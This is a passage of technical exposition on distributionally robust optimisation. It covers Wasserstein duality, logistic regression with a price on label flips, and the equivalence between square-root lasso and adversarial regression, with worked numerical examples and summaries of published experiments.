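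The converse can fail, for example with one data point at $x = 0$, cost $x^2$ and three candidate models with linear losses. A model with loss $b + sx$ has penalised value $b + s^2/(4\gamma)$ and worst-case loss $b + s\sqrt\rho$.

| Model | Loss at $x$ | Penalised value at $\gamma = 2$ | Worst-case loss at $\rho = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 + x$ | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| B | $3x$ | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| C | $0.6 + 2x$ | 1.1 | 1.6 |

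At $\gamma = 2$, penalised training selects C. The adversary then moves the data point by $2/(2 \cdot 2) = 0.5$, so the achieved budget is 0.25. At that budget, both A and B have a lower worst-case loss than C. Constrained training would not select C at any other budget either. The average of the worst-case losses of A and B is $0.5 + 2\sqrt\rho$, which is always 0.1 below the worst-case loss of C, so at least one of the two models has a lower loss than C.

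A loss that is convex in $\theta$ rules this example out. The model halfway between A and B would then have a loss of at most $0.5 + 2x$ at every $x$, so it would beat C in the penalised problem as well as the budget problem. More generally, $\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_0)]$ is a supremum of expressions that each add a term convex in $\theta$ to a term linear in $\gamma$, so it is jointly convex in $(\theta, \gamma)$. At a penalised solution, with $\rho$ set to the achieved budget, changing $\theta$ alone or $\gamma$ alone cannot lower this function. If the function is also differentiable there, the pair is a joint minimum, and the penalised solution also solves the budget problem.

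Neural networks have losses that are not convex in their parameters. If the adversary has found the maximisers for a trained network, they still give the exact worst-case loss at the achieved budget. But a different network, which training with the same penalty coefficient would not select, may have a lower worst-case loss at that budget.

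## Logistic regression with a price on changing labels

Logistic regression has a loss that is convex in its weights, and it is simple enough that both worst-case losses have a closed form. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, worked out the budget version for an adversary who may change labels as well as inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, extended it to other losses. Their transport cost function for classification is

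$$c((x, y), (x_0, y_0)) = \lVert x - x_0 \rVert + \kappa\, \mathbf{1}\{y \neq y_0\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \neq y_0\}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The first term is plain distance in some norm, not squared distance as in most of the earlier examples. The label price $\kappa$ is therefore in units of distance, and flipping a label costs as much as moving the input by $\kappa$. Below, $\theta$ is the weight vector, $m = y\,\theta \cdot x$ is the margin, and inputs may move anywhere in Euclidean space.

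### Labels that cannot change

Suppose first that $\kappa$ is infinite. At any $\gamma > 0$, a destination with the wrong label then has value $-\infty$ in the surrogate, so only the true label remains:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) = \sup_{x} \{\ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) - \gamma \lVert x - x_0 \rVert\}.$$

An infinite label price also fixes the class proportions. Moving any mass from one label to the other would make the average transport cost infinite, so every distribution at finite cost from the sample has the sample's share of positive labels. If 70% of the sample is positive, a test population that is 50% positive lies outside every budget, even if each class has the same input distribution as in the sample. With a finite label price, the adversary could reach that population at a cost of at least $0.2\kappa$.

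Because no mass crosses between the classes, the transport cost splits into one problem per class. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the class proportions, and let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of inputs within each class. Then

$$W_c(P, \hat P) = p_+\, W(P_+, \hat P_+) + p_-\, W(P_-, \hat P_-),$$

where $W$ is the transport cost for inputs alone. Any plan of finite cost consists of one plan for the positive inputs and another for the negative ones, and the adversary can make each as cheap as possible without affecting the other. The budget still covers both classes together, so the adversary may spend all of it on one of them.

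In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that no distribution within the budget can give both labels to the same input. That is too strong, because the adversary can move a little of a positive point's mass onto a negative point at finite cost. In 2019 they claimed only that the adversary can spread inputs out but cannot flip their labels.

### Plain distance gives norm regularisation

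The logistic loss has Lipschitz constant $\lVert \theta \rVert_*$ in the input, so no move is worth its price if $\gamma \ge \lVert \theta \rVert_*$. If $\gamma < \lVert \theta \rVert_*$, the adversary can push the input ever further in the most harmful direction. Far enough out, the loss rises by almost $\lVert \theta \rVert_*$ per unit of distance, which exceeds the price, so the gain is unlimited:

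$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) = \begin{cases} \ell(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) & \text{if } \lVert \theta \rVert_* \le \gamma, \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues reach the same result by writing the logistic loss as the upper envelope of infinitely many linear functions. (Their lemma prints $-\infty$ for the second case, but the proof gives $+\infty$.)

For the earlier classifier with dual norm 5, a penalty of 4.57 per unit of squared distance allowed only small moves. If the penalty applies to unsquared distance instead, the adversary can cause unlimited loss at 4.57 per unit and moves nothing at 5 or more.

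The budget formula is the minimum over $\gamma$ of $\gamma\rho$ plus the average surrogate. This sum is finite only when $\gamma \ge \lVert \theta \rVert_*$, and it is smallest at $\gamma = \lVert \theta \rVert_*$. The penalised and constrained adversaries therefore lead to different training problems.

| Adversary's rule, with $\kappa$ infinite | Training problem |
|---|---|
| Spend at most the budget $\rho$ | Minimise average loss $+\; \rho \lVert \theta \rVert_*$ |
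| Pay a fixed price $\gamma$ | Minimise average loss subject to $\lVert \theta \rVert_* \le \gamma$ |

A limit on the adversary's perturbations leads to a penalty on the model's weights, while a penalty on the perturbations leads to a limit on the weights. Statisticians have long used both ways of controlling the weights to reduce overfitting. Because the loss is convex in $\theta$, each problem can recover every solution of the other, but the matching values of $\rho$ and $\gamma$ depend on the data.

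The norm on inputs determines the regulariser. If the adversary measures distance in the max norm, the regulariser is the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. If the adversary uses Euclidean distance, the regulariser is the Euclidean norm of the weights. Practitioners more often penalise the square of that norm. No budget produces the squared penalty directly, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that the two penalties yield the same solutions when their coefficients are suitably matched.

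### A sliver of mass sent far away

Suppose three data points have margins 4, 0.5 and −1, the model has $\lVert \theta \rVert_* = 1$, and the budget is $\rho = 0.1$. With $\kappa$ infinite, the worst-case loss exceeds the average training loss by $\rho \lVert \theta \rVert_* = 0.1$. No distribution attains this worst-case loss, but some come close.

The total budget for the three points is 0.3. An adversary who cannot split a point's mass does best by moving the point with margin −1 by the full 0.3, which raises the average loss by 0.076. Moving a hundredth of that point's mass by 30 raises it by 0.099, and moving a thousandth by 300 raises it by 0.0999. The adversary always gains by moving less mass further, because the logistic curve gets steeper as the margin falls and its slope approaches 1 without reaching it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct such a sequence of distributions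 for any convex loss with a Lipschitz constant. They also show that the adversary loses nothing by keeping points whole if, for every choice of weights, some training point is already where the loss is steepest. The logistic loss never meets this condition.

The achieved budget therefore can't be used to match a penalty to a budget here. At any price of at least $\lVert \theta \rVert_*$ the penalised adversary spends nothing, and at any lower price it has no best move, so no price makes it spend 0.1. The price $\gamma = \lVert \theta \rVert_*$ still attains the minimum in the budget formula at every positive budget, because the worst-case loss is a straight line in $\rho$ with that slope.

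These results require an unbounded input space. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so an adversary who respects the range cannot move any input very far, and average loss plus $\rho \lVert \theta \rVert_*$ is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The exact problem becomes much harder to solve, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point to a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra for it.

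### Flipping a label costs the model its margin

Now let $\kappa$ be finite. Flipping a label turns the margin $m$ into $-m$, and

$$\log(1 + e^{m}) = m + \log(1 + e^{-m}),$$

so the flip raises the logistic loss by exactly $m$. Other losses give messier results. With the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - m)$, which support vector machines use, a flip adds $2m$ for margins between −1 and 1 and $1 + m$ for larger ones.

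The loss under the flipped label has the same Lipschitz constant as before, so at $\gamma \ge \lVert \theta \rVert_*$ it still doesn't pay to move the input. The penalised adversary either leaves the point alone or flips its label on the spot, for a fee of $\gamma\kappa$:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; (x, y)) = \ell(\theta; (x, y)) + \max(0,\, m - \gamma\kappa).$$

At lower prices the surrogate is infinite, as before. Substituting it into the budget formula gives the worst-case loss that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derived:

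$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \min_{\gamma \ge \lVert \theta \rVert_*} \Big\{ \gamma\rho + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\, m_i - \gamma\kappa) \Big\}.$$

Training solves a single convex program that minimises this over $\theta$ and $\gamma$ together. On 1,000 samples, the paper's solver took 9.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 for norm-regularised logistic regression and 2.1 for unregularised logistic regression.

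With $\kappa = 2$, flipping the labels of the three data points has these effects.

| Margin | Loss before | Increase from a flip | Increase per unit of transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1.313 | −1 | −0.5 |

Moving an input raises the loss by at most $\lVert \theta \rVert_* = 1$ per unit of cost, whereas flipping the first point's label raises that point's loss by 4 at a cost of 2. The adversary therefore does best to use its whole budget on the flip. The total budget of 0.3 is enough to flip 15% of the point's mass, which raises the average loss by $0.15 \cdot 4/3 = 0.2$. The dual formula gives the same value at $\gamma = 2$, where no margin exceeds $\gamma\kappa = 4$ and the added loss is $2 \cdot 0.1 = 0.2$. At $\gamma = 1$ it gives a larger value, $0.1 + 2/3$. The added loss was 0.1 with $\kappa$ infinite, so allowing label changes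 doubles it.

At a budget of $\rho = 2/3$, the adversary has flipped the whole first point and added 1.333 to the average loss. It has no worthwhile flips left, so it uses any further budget to move inputs. This adds 1 to the average loss per unit of budget, bringing the total increase to 1.667 at $\rho = 1$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues express this choice as a small linear program that divides the budget between flips and moves. In the solution, the adversary flips labels in order of margin until moving an input adds more loss per unit of budget.

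Confident correct predictions come first in that order because flipping their labels increases the loss most, from nearly zero to nearly $m$. Flipping a label beats moving the input only if $m/\kappa > \lVert \theta \rVert_*$, or equivalently if $m / \lVert \theta \rVert_* > \kappa$. Since $m / \lVert \theta \rVert_*$ is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the adversary flips a label only if the input lies more than $\kappa$ from the boundary on the correct side. A boundary through the origin is at most $\lVert x \rVert$ from $x$, so any $\kappa$ at least as large as the largest input norm in the sample has the same effect on the budget problem as an infinite $\kappa$.

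The adversary prefers confident points because of the logistic loss, not the label price. Suppose it wants to raise the error rate instead, with a point on the boundary counting as an error. It can make a correct prediction wrong by moving the input to the boundary or by flipping the label, and it will choose whichever uses less of the budget. In the example, the point with margin 0.5 has to move only 0.5, so the adversary spends its budget of 0.3 moving 60% of that point's mass and leaves the confident point unchanged. The error rate rises from 33% to 53%.

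### Which label errors a finite price describes

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret $\kappa$ as the modeller's trust in the labels. The ratio $\rho/\kappa$ makes this more concrete because it is the largest share of labels that the adversary can flip, which is 5% in the three-point example.

Random label noise has a similar effect on training. If each label flips with probability $q$, the expected loss at a point is $\log(1 + e^{-m}) + qm$. The adversary and the noise give exactly the same loss when all margins are equal, as in a model with one feature and a sample where $yx = 1$ for every data point. With $\rho = 0.05$ and $\kappa$ infinite, training this model minimises $\log(1 + e^{-\theta}) + 0.05\,\theta$. The solution is $\theta = \log 19 \approx 2.94$, which assigns the observed label a probability of 95%. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the adversary can flip 10% of the labels, so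 the second term becomes $0.1\,\theta$. The solution is then $\theta = \log 9 \approx 2.20$, and the probability falls to 90%. Ordinary logistic regression would learn this same weight from a large sample with a random 10% of these labels flipped.

When margins differ, the adversary raises the average loss more than random label noise does because it flips the labels with the largest margins. Flipping a random 5% of labels in the three-point example would raise the average loss by 0.058, compared with 0.2 for the adversary.

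A finite label price therefore suits data in which even a clear-cut case may be mislabelled, for instance through a clerical mistake, and in which a confident wrong prediction would do serious harm. It is a poor model of labels that are unreliable mainly in borderline cases, because the adversary with logistic loss gains little from flipping those labels and leaves them unchanged.

A finite $\kappa$ also does not discount errors already in the training data. If a mislabelled training point lies far on the wrong side of the boundary, it has a large negative margin. The adversary never flips its label back, because that would lower the loss, so the point keeps its full influence on the average loss. A finite $\kappa$ only discourages large positive margins at other points.

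Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat errors in the training data and changes at test time as separate problems. Someone inspects a clean sample and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with arbitrary points. The learner sees only the corrupted sample but must do well on every test distribution within a transport budget of the clean distribution. They argue that many earlier methods, which enlarge the set of distributions around the corrupted sample, in effect treat training outliers as test-time outliers. For linear models with convex Lipschitz losses, they use a 2019 result by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues to turn the budget problem into a norm-regularised loss, then solve it with an algorithm that replaces averages over the inputs with estimates that resist outliers. If the clean inputs have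 bounded covariance, the error in the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

### Infinite costs and zero times infinity

The duality theorem needs some care when the label price is infinite. Sinha and colleagues state it for continuous costs with finite values, yet they hold labels fixed by giving label changes an infinite cost. In their appendix, they rewrite the surrogate for this case and adapt the later theorems on convergence and sampling error, but they don't prove duality again.

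We can supply the missing step by treating each class separately. Within a class the cost is finite and continuous, so the theorem gives the penalised equality there. No plan of finite cost moves mass between the classes, so adding the two equalities, weighted by $p_+$ and $p_-$, gives the equality for the whole sample. The budget formula then follows from the concavity of $\mathcal{L}$, which holds even when the cost can be infinite. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing infinite costs from the start.

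At $\gamma = 0$ the penalty on a label change is zero times infinity, and the value assigned to this product differs between papers. Sinha et al. and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh et al. set it to 0, which lets the adversary change labels at $\gamma = 0$ even though it cannot do so at any positive $\gamma$. Zhang et al. set it to infinity, so labels stay fixed at $\gamma = 0$ as well.

The choice makes no difference for a logistic model with nonzero weights on its inputs, because the surrogate is infinite at $\gamma = 0$ either way. It matters for a model that ignores its inputs. Suppose such a model gives every input a 90% probability of being positive, and every label in the sample is positive. Its loss is 0.105, and no adversary can raise it while labels are fixed. The surrogate is also 0.105 at every positive price. At $\gamma = 0$ it stays at 0.105 under the convention of Zhang and colleagues,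 but jumps to 2.303, the loss on a negative label, if the product is set to 0. The budget formula gives 0.105 in both cases, because its value approaches 0.105 as the price approaches zero. But if the product is set to 0, no price attains that value.

Each convention for $0 \cdot \infty$ has a sensible use. Sinha and colleagues write the label cost as $\infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \neq y_0\}$, which has to be 0 when the labels agree, because otherwise even an unchanged point would have infinite cost. When the price is 0 and the total cost is infinite, setting their product to infinity keeps forbidden moves forbidden. Defining the label cost as 0 for equal labels and infinity otherwise removes the conflict.

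### When moving an input should change its label

One objection to fixed labels is that an input's true label should change if the adversary moves the input far enough. A handwritten 3 redrawn until it looks like an 8 is now an 8, so a model that classifies it as an 8 is correct. With $\kappa$ infinite, the robust loss still counts this prediction as an error.

Sinha and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens in practice. They searched for the smallest perturbations that changed their robust digit classifier's prediction. Judging a few examples by eye, they reported that the resulting images looked like other digits.

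The objection is especially strong for logistic regression with plain distance, where the near-optimal adversary moves a tiny fraction of the mass arbitrarily far past the boundary while keeping its old label. If the true label changed exactly where the model's prediction does, no move could raise a correctly classified point's loss above $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the loss on the boundary. With fixed labels, the loss can grow without bound. A small budget still allows these moves because it limits only the average distance. A limit on the length of every move would exclude them, if it were short enough that labels really do stay the same.

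A finite $\kappa$ does not answer the objection either. It lets the adversary flip labels, but the adversary can still move an input far away and keep its old label at the same cost as before. Flipping a label also costs the same however far the input moves, although a flip is far more plausible after a long move than after none. To answer the objection, the cost would have to link label flips to the distance moved.

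This weakens one justification for norm regularisation, the claim that $\rho \lVert \theta \rVert_*$ measures the harm from plausible changes in the data, but it does not make norm regularisation a bad method.

### Experiments with a finite label price

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared unregularised logistic regression, the norm-regularised version ($\kappa = \infty$) and the version with $\kappa = 1$ on six classification tasks. Three tasks used standard tabular datasets. In the other three, the model was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. They measured distance as the sum of absolute changes across features. The table gives averages over 100 random trials. Tail loss, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average logistic loss over the worst-predicted share of test cases.

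| Task | Accuracy, unregularised | Accuracy, $\kappa = \infty$ | Accuracy, $\kappa = 1$ | Tail loss, $\kappa = \infty$ | Tail loss, $\kappa = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 84.8% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Thoracic surgery | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 93.7% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.45 | 1.09 |
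| Digits 5 and 6 | 94.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 1.35 | 0.84 |

The finite price improved accuracy on every task, by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. On the three tabular datasets, the gain was well within the spread between trials (standard deviation 1.2 to 3.1 points). Tail loss fell by 4% to 43%. The formulas predict a fall, since the loss on a confident mistake is about the size of its margin, and a finite $\kappa$ discourages large margins. The authors attribute the advantage to uncertainty in the labels, but they did not vary the amount of label noise, so the gains could equally well come from discouraging large margins.

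In a simulation with ten features and $\kappa = 1$, the worst-case training value exceeded the test loss in 95% of runs once the budget reached about 0.2 with 10 training samples, 0.02 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. Accuracy improved as the budget grew towards these levels and declined beyond them. In another simulation with 100 samples, budgets of 0.1 or more drove the weights to roughly zero, so the model gave every input a probability of about one half. With $\kappa$ infinite, zero weights are optimal once $\rho$ reaches half the norm of the average of $y_i x_i$.

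The 2019 experiments of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used support vector machines, so they are evidence about the label price but not about the logistic formulas. With 500 training images of two similar digits, $\kappa = 0.25$ gave better test accuracy than the four other values they tried, some smaller and some larger, at every budget and for all three pairs of digits. The best budget was also easier to find than with $\kappa$ infinite, because accuracy stayed near its peak over a wider range of budgets.

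In that comparison, they chose the best $\kappa$ using the test results. When they instead chose $\kappa$ and the budget by cross-validation on the training data, the benefit depended on the type of model. Accuracy in telling 3 from 8 rose from 95.2% to 97.0% with a polynomial kernel (a way of fitting curved boundaries), but only from 97.0% to 97.2% with a Gaussian kernel. The candidates in these digit experiments included $\kappa = \infty$, so cross-validation could have chosen that value too. On ten tabular datasets with three choices of norm each, the model with a finite $\kappa$ was better at ranking positive cases above negative ones in 24 of the 30 comparisons, worse in five and equally good in one. These results are somewhat more mixed than the consistent advantage they describe.

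## Linear regression and the square-root lasso

In linear regression, the output $y$ is a number instead of a class label. With weights $\beta$, the model predicts $\beta \cdot x$ for an input $x$, and its training loss on a data point $(x, y)$ is the squared residual $r^2$, where $r = y - \beta \cdot x$. Suppose the adversary's cost is the squared distance in some norm for moving an input, and infinite for changing an output. Both worst-case losses then have exact formulas that involve only the residuals and the dual norm $\lVert \beta \rVert_*$.

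### From one residual to a training objective

Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes the prediction by at most $t \lVert \beta \rVert_*$. The adversary pushes the prediction away from $y$, so the residual grows from $|r|$ to $|r| + t\lVert \beta \rVert_*$, and the surrogate is

$$\phi_\gamma = \sup_{t \ge 0} \left\{(|r| + t\lVert \beta \rVert_*)^2 - \gamma t^2\right\} = \sup_{t \ge 0} \left\{r^2 + 2|r|\lVert \beta \rVert_*\, t - (\gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2)\, t^2\right\}.$$

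If $\gamma > \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2$, this is a downward-opening parabola in $t$ with its peak at $t = |r|\lVert \beta \rVert_* / (\gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2)$. Substituting this distance gives

$$\phi_\gamma = \frac{\gamma\, r^2}{\gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2}.$$

At lower prices the surrogate is infinite. (At exactly $\gamma = \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2$ it is infinite unless the residual is zero.)

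Let $M$ be the mean squared residual. The worst-case loss under a budget $\rho$ is the minimum over $\gamma$ of

$$\gamma\rho + \frac{\gamma M}{\gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2}.$$

Writing $u = \gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2$ turns this into $M + \rho\lVert \beta \rVert_*^2 + \rho u + M\lVert \beta \rVert_*^2/u$, which is smallest at $u = \lVert \beta \rVert_* \sqrt{M/\rho}$. The result is a perfect square:

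$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) = \left(\sqrt{M} + \sqrt{\rho}\, \lVert \beta \rVert_*\right)^2.$$

Minimising the square is the same as minimising $\sqrt{M} + \sqrt{\rho}\,\lVert \beta \rVert_*$, since neither term is negative. Under the max norm, the second term is a multiple of the sum of absolute weights, as in logistic regression, and the objective is that of the square-root lasso. The ordinary lasso, a standard regression method, adds a multiple of the same sum to $M$ instead of $\sqrt{M}$. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved the equivalence with the square-root lasso, with $\sqrt{\rho}$ as the regularisation coefficient.

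Suppose two data points have residuals 1 and 3, the model has $\lVert \beta \rVert_* = 1$, and the budget is $\rho = 0.25$. Then $M = 5$ and the worst-case loss is $(\sqrt5 + 0.5)^2 \approx 7.49$, with the minimum at $\gamma \approx 5.47$. At this value of $\gamma$, the adversary moves the inputs by 0.224 and 0.671. The average squared distance is 0.25, which equals the budget, whereas the two did not match in logistic regression with plain distance.

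The budget adversary increases every residual by the same percentage, here 22%. An adversary with a common radius $\varepsilon$ instead adds the same amount, $\varepsilon\lVert \beta \rVert_*$, to every residual. Training against this adversary is called adversarial linear regression, and its worst-case loss is

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (|r_i| + \varepsilon\lVert \beta \rVert_*)^2 = M + 2\varepsilon \lVert \beta \rVert_* \cdot \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |r_i| + \varepsilon^2 \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2.$$

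In the example, a radius of 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of 7.25. When $\varepsilon = \sqrt\rho$, the two losses differ only in the middle term, which contains the root-mean-square residual (2.236) for the budget adversary and the mean absolute residual (2) for the radius adversary. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (Xie, 2026) equates a fixed radius with a budget for a related quadratic loss, but one-dimensional data at 1 and 3 again give 7.25 for the radius and 7.49 for the budget.

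### Outputs that can move

Blanchet and colleagues also consider an adversary who may change the output. If the cost is the squared distance between the full data points $(x, y)$, the dual norm of $(\beta, -1)$ replaces that of $\beta$. With Euclidean distance, the example's norm rises from 1 to $\sqrt2$ and the worst-case loss from 7.49 to about 8.66.

If the response can be perturbed along with the features, the effect on the fitted model depends on the norm. Under the max norm, the dual norm of $(\beta, -1)$ is $\lVert \beta \rVert_1 + 1$, which only adds a constant to the objective, so the solution is still that of the square-root lasso. Under Euclidean distance, the penalty becomes $\sqrt{\lVert \beta \rVert_2^2 + 1}$, which is nearly flat around zero and so shrinks small weights less than $\lVert \beta \rVert_2$ does.

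Output changes can also have an intermediate weight $\kappa$, so that a change of $v$ adds $\kappa v^2$ to the squared Euclidean distance. The same calculation then gives $\sqrt{\lVert \beta \rVert_2^2 + 1/\kappa}$. This tends to $\lVert \beta \rVert_2$, the value for fixed outputs, as $\kappa$ grows.

### The cost must grow as fast as the loss

The threshold at $\gamma = \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2$ exists because the squared loss and the squared distance grow at the same rate. If the penalty grew more slowly than the loss, no value of $\gamma$ would keep the penalised worst-case loss finite.

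If the transport cost is distance to the power $p$, moving a fraction $\rho/D^p$ of the mass a distance $D$ uses the whole budget and adds roughly $\rho\lVert \beta \rVert_*^2 D^{2-p}$ to the loss. In the example, with $p = 1$, a budget of 0.25 and $D = 1{,}000$, the added loss is about 250. For $p < 2$ it grows without limit as $D$ increases, so every model with nonzero weights has an infinite worst-case loss at every positive budget, and training would return zero weights.

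The surrogate is finite only if the transport cost grows at least as fast as the loss. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for using Lipschitz losses, because when the cost is plain distance, any loss that grows like a power of the prediction greater than one has an infinite worst case. If the cost and the loss grow at the same rate, the penalty coefficient must also be large enough, as in logistic regression with plain distance. For squared loss with $p > 2$, the cost eventually outgrows the loss at any positive coefficient, so the surrogate is always finite.

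### Orders between 2 and infinity

Stefansson and colleagues study all the orders that this rule allows, from $p = 2$ to $p = \infty$, with outputs held fixed. They limit the $p$-Wasserstein distance to $\delta$, which for finite $p$ means a budget of $\rho = \delta^p$. Their main theorem extends the separate radii $t_i$, described earlier for $p = 2$, to every order. The worst-case loss equals

$$\sup_{t_1, \dots, t_n \ge 0} \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (|r_i| + t_i \lVert \beta \rVert_*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p \le \delta^p.$$

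At $p = \infty$ the constraint becomes $t_i \le \delta$ for every point. The theorem thus covers a range of problems from the square-root lasso to adversarial linear regression. For the two residuals in the example, with $\lVert \beta \rVert_* = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, it gives these values.

| Order $p$ | Move at residual 1 | Move at residual 3 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.671 | 7.49 |
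| 3 | 0.362 | 0.587 | 7.36 |
| 6 | 0.447 | 0.534 | 7.29 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.25 |

A higher order makes long moves more expensive relative to short ones, so the adversary spreads its perturbations more evenly and does less damage.

The proof for finite $p$ describes each move by what it costs, $\nu_i = t_i^p$, instead of by its length. The loss at a data point is then

$$r_i^2 + 2|r_i|\lVert \beta \rVert_*\, \nu_i^{1/p} + \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2\, \nu_i^{2/p}.$$

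For $p \ge 2$ neither exponent exceeds 1, so this expression is concave in $\nu_i$. Choosing the $\nu_i$ is therefore a concave maximisation problem, and by standard duality it has the same value as the problem over distributions. Splitting a point's mass does not increase the worst-case loss, even when there is only one data point. For $p < 2$ the exponent $2/p$ exceeds 1, so the expression is convex for large $\nu_i$ and the argument fails.

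### From a perfect fit to zero weights

As $\delta$ grows, the trained model goes from fitting the data as closely as possible to ignoring the inputs. Stefansson and colleagues calculate where both extremes begin. Zero weights are optimal if and only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\left\lVert \frac1n \sum_i y_i x_i \right\rVert}{\left(\frac1n \sum_i |y_i|^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

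The denominator is the root-mean-square output for $p = 2$ and the mean absolute output for $p = \infty$. The weights therefore reach zero in the square-root lasso at a $\delta$ no larger than in adversarial linear regression.

The other extreme concerns models with more features than data points. If no input is a linear combination of the others, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Among these interpolators, the one with the smallest dual norm is optimal for every $\delta$ up to a positive threshold. Let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as rows, and let $\alpha$ range over the vectors that maximise $\alpha \cdot y$ subject to $\lVert X^\top \alpha \rVert \le 1$. The threshold is

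$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n\, \min_\alpha \lVert \alpha \rVert_2} \;\text{ for } p = 2, \qquad \frac{1}{n\, \min_\alpha \lVert \alpha \rVert_\infty} \;\text{ for every } p > 2.$$

The threshold at $p = 2$ is at least as large as the threshold for $p > 2$, because giving up a perfect fit adds a term proportional to the root-mean-square residual when $p = 2$ and to the mean absolute residual when $p > 2$. The mean absolute residual is never larger than the root-mean-square residual.

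The difference can be large. Suppose two inputs of length 1 are at right angles, their outputs are 1 and 3, and the adversary uses Euclidean distance. The square-root objective ($p = 2$) gives a perfect fit up to $\delta = 0.707$ and zero weights for any larger $\delta$. Adversarial linear regression gives a perfect fit only up to $\delta = 0.527$, after which the weights shrink gradually, reaching zero at $\delta = 0.791$.

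Training with a fixed penalty coefficient $\gamma$ differs from training with a fixed budget at both extremes. It minimises $\gamma M/(\gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2)$ over weights with $\lVert \beta \rVert_*^2 < \gamma$. Away from the extremes, setting the derivatives to zero shows that each solution also solves the budget problem at its achieved budget, $M\lVert \beta \rVert_*^2/(\gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2)^2$. But no positive $\gamma$ makes all the weights exactly zero unless ordinary least squares does too, because near zero the factor multiplying $M$ grows only with the square of the weights, while $M$ falls in proportion to them.

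The surrogate is zero for every interpolator whose squared dual norm is below the penalty coefficient. The penalised adversary leaves the data unperturbed for these interpolators, and minimising the surrogate does not favour any one of them. The constrained adversary does distinguish between them, because its worst-case loss on an interpolator is $\rho\lVert \beta \rVert_*^2$. For the surrogate to single out the interpolator with the smallest dual norm, the penalty coefficient would have to equal the square of that norm, which is unknown before training.

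### Choosing the budget

One way to choose a budget is to make it large enough that the set of allowed distributions probably includes the one that generated the data. This can require a lot of data, because the distance between a sample of $n$ points and its source shrinks only at about the rate $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many data points.

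Blanchet and colleagues propose a less demanding criterion. They look for the smallest budget that allows some distribution under which the true weights would be optimal. For least squares, this means a distribution $P$ under which the true model's residuals are uncorrelated with the features:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[(Y - \beta_{\text{true}} \cdot X)\, X] = 0.$$

Estimating a mean shows why the required budget is so small. If the sample mean is off by $a$, shifting every data point by $a$ makes the true mean optimal. With squared distance, this shift requires a budget of $a^2$, whose expected value is the variance divided by $n$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

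In regression, the required budget also shrinks as $1/n$ when the number of features is fixed, so the regularisation coefficient $\sqrt\rho$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The exact budget depends on the unknown weights, but Blanchet and colleagues derive an upper bound that does not. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of the inputs, then for large samples $n$ times the required budget is at most

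$$\frac{\pi}{\pi - 2}\, \lVert Z \rVert^2 \approx 2.75\, \lVert Z \rVert^2,$$

in the sense that each of its percentiles is no higher. Here $Z$ is a normal random vector with mean zero and covariance $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$, and the norm is the one that measures how far inputs move. To choose a budget with 95% confidence, one simulates $Z$, takes the 95th percentile of the bound and divides by $n$.

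For the square-root lasso with 300 standardised features and 350 data points, a standard estimate of the largest component of $Z$ gives $\sqrt\rho \approx 0.33$. The paper's closed formula for many features gives 0.55, because it multiplies by 2.75 when the square root of 2.75 would be enough.

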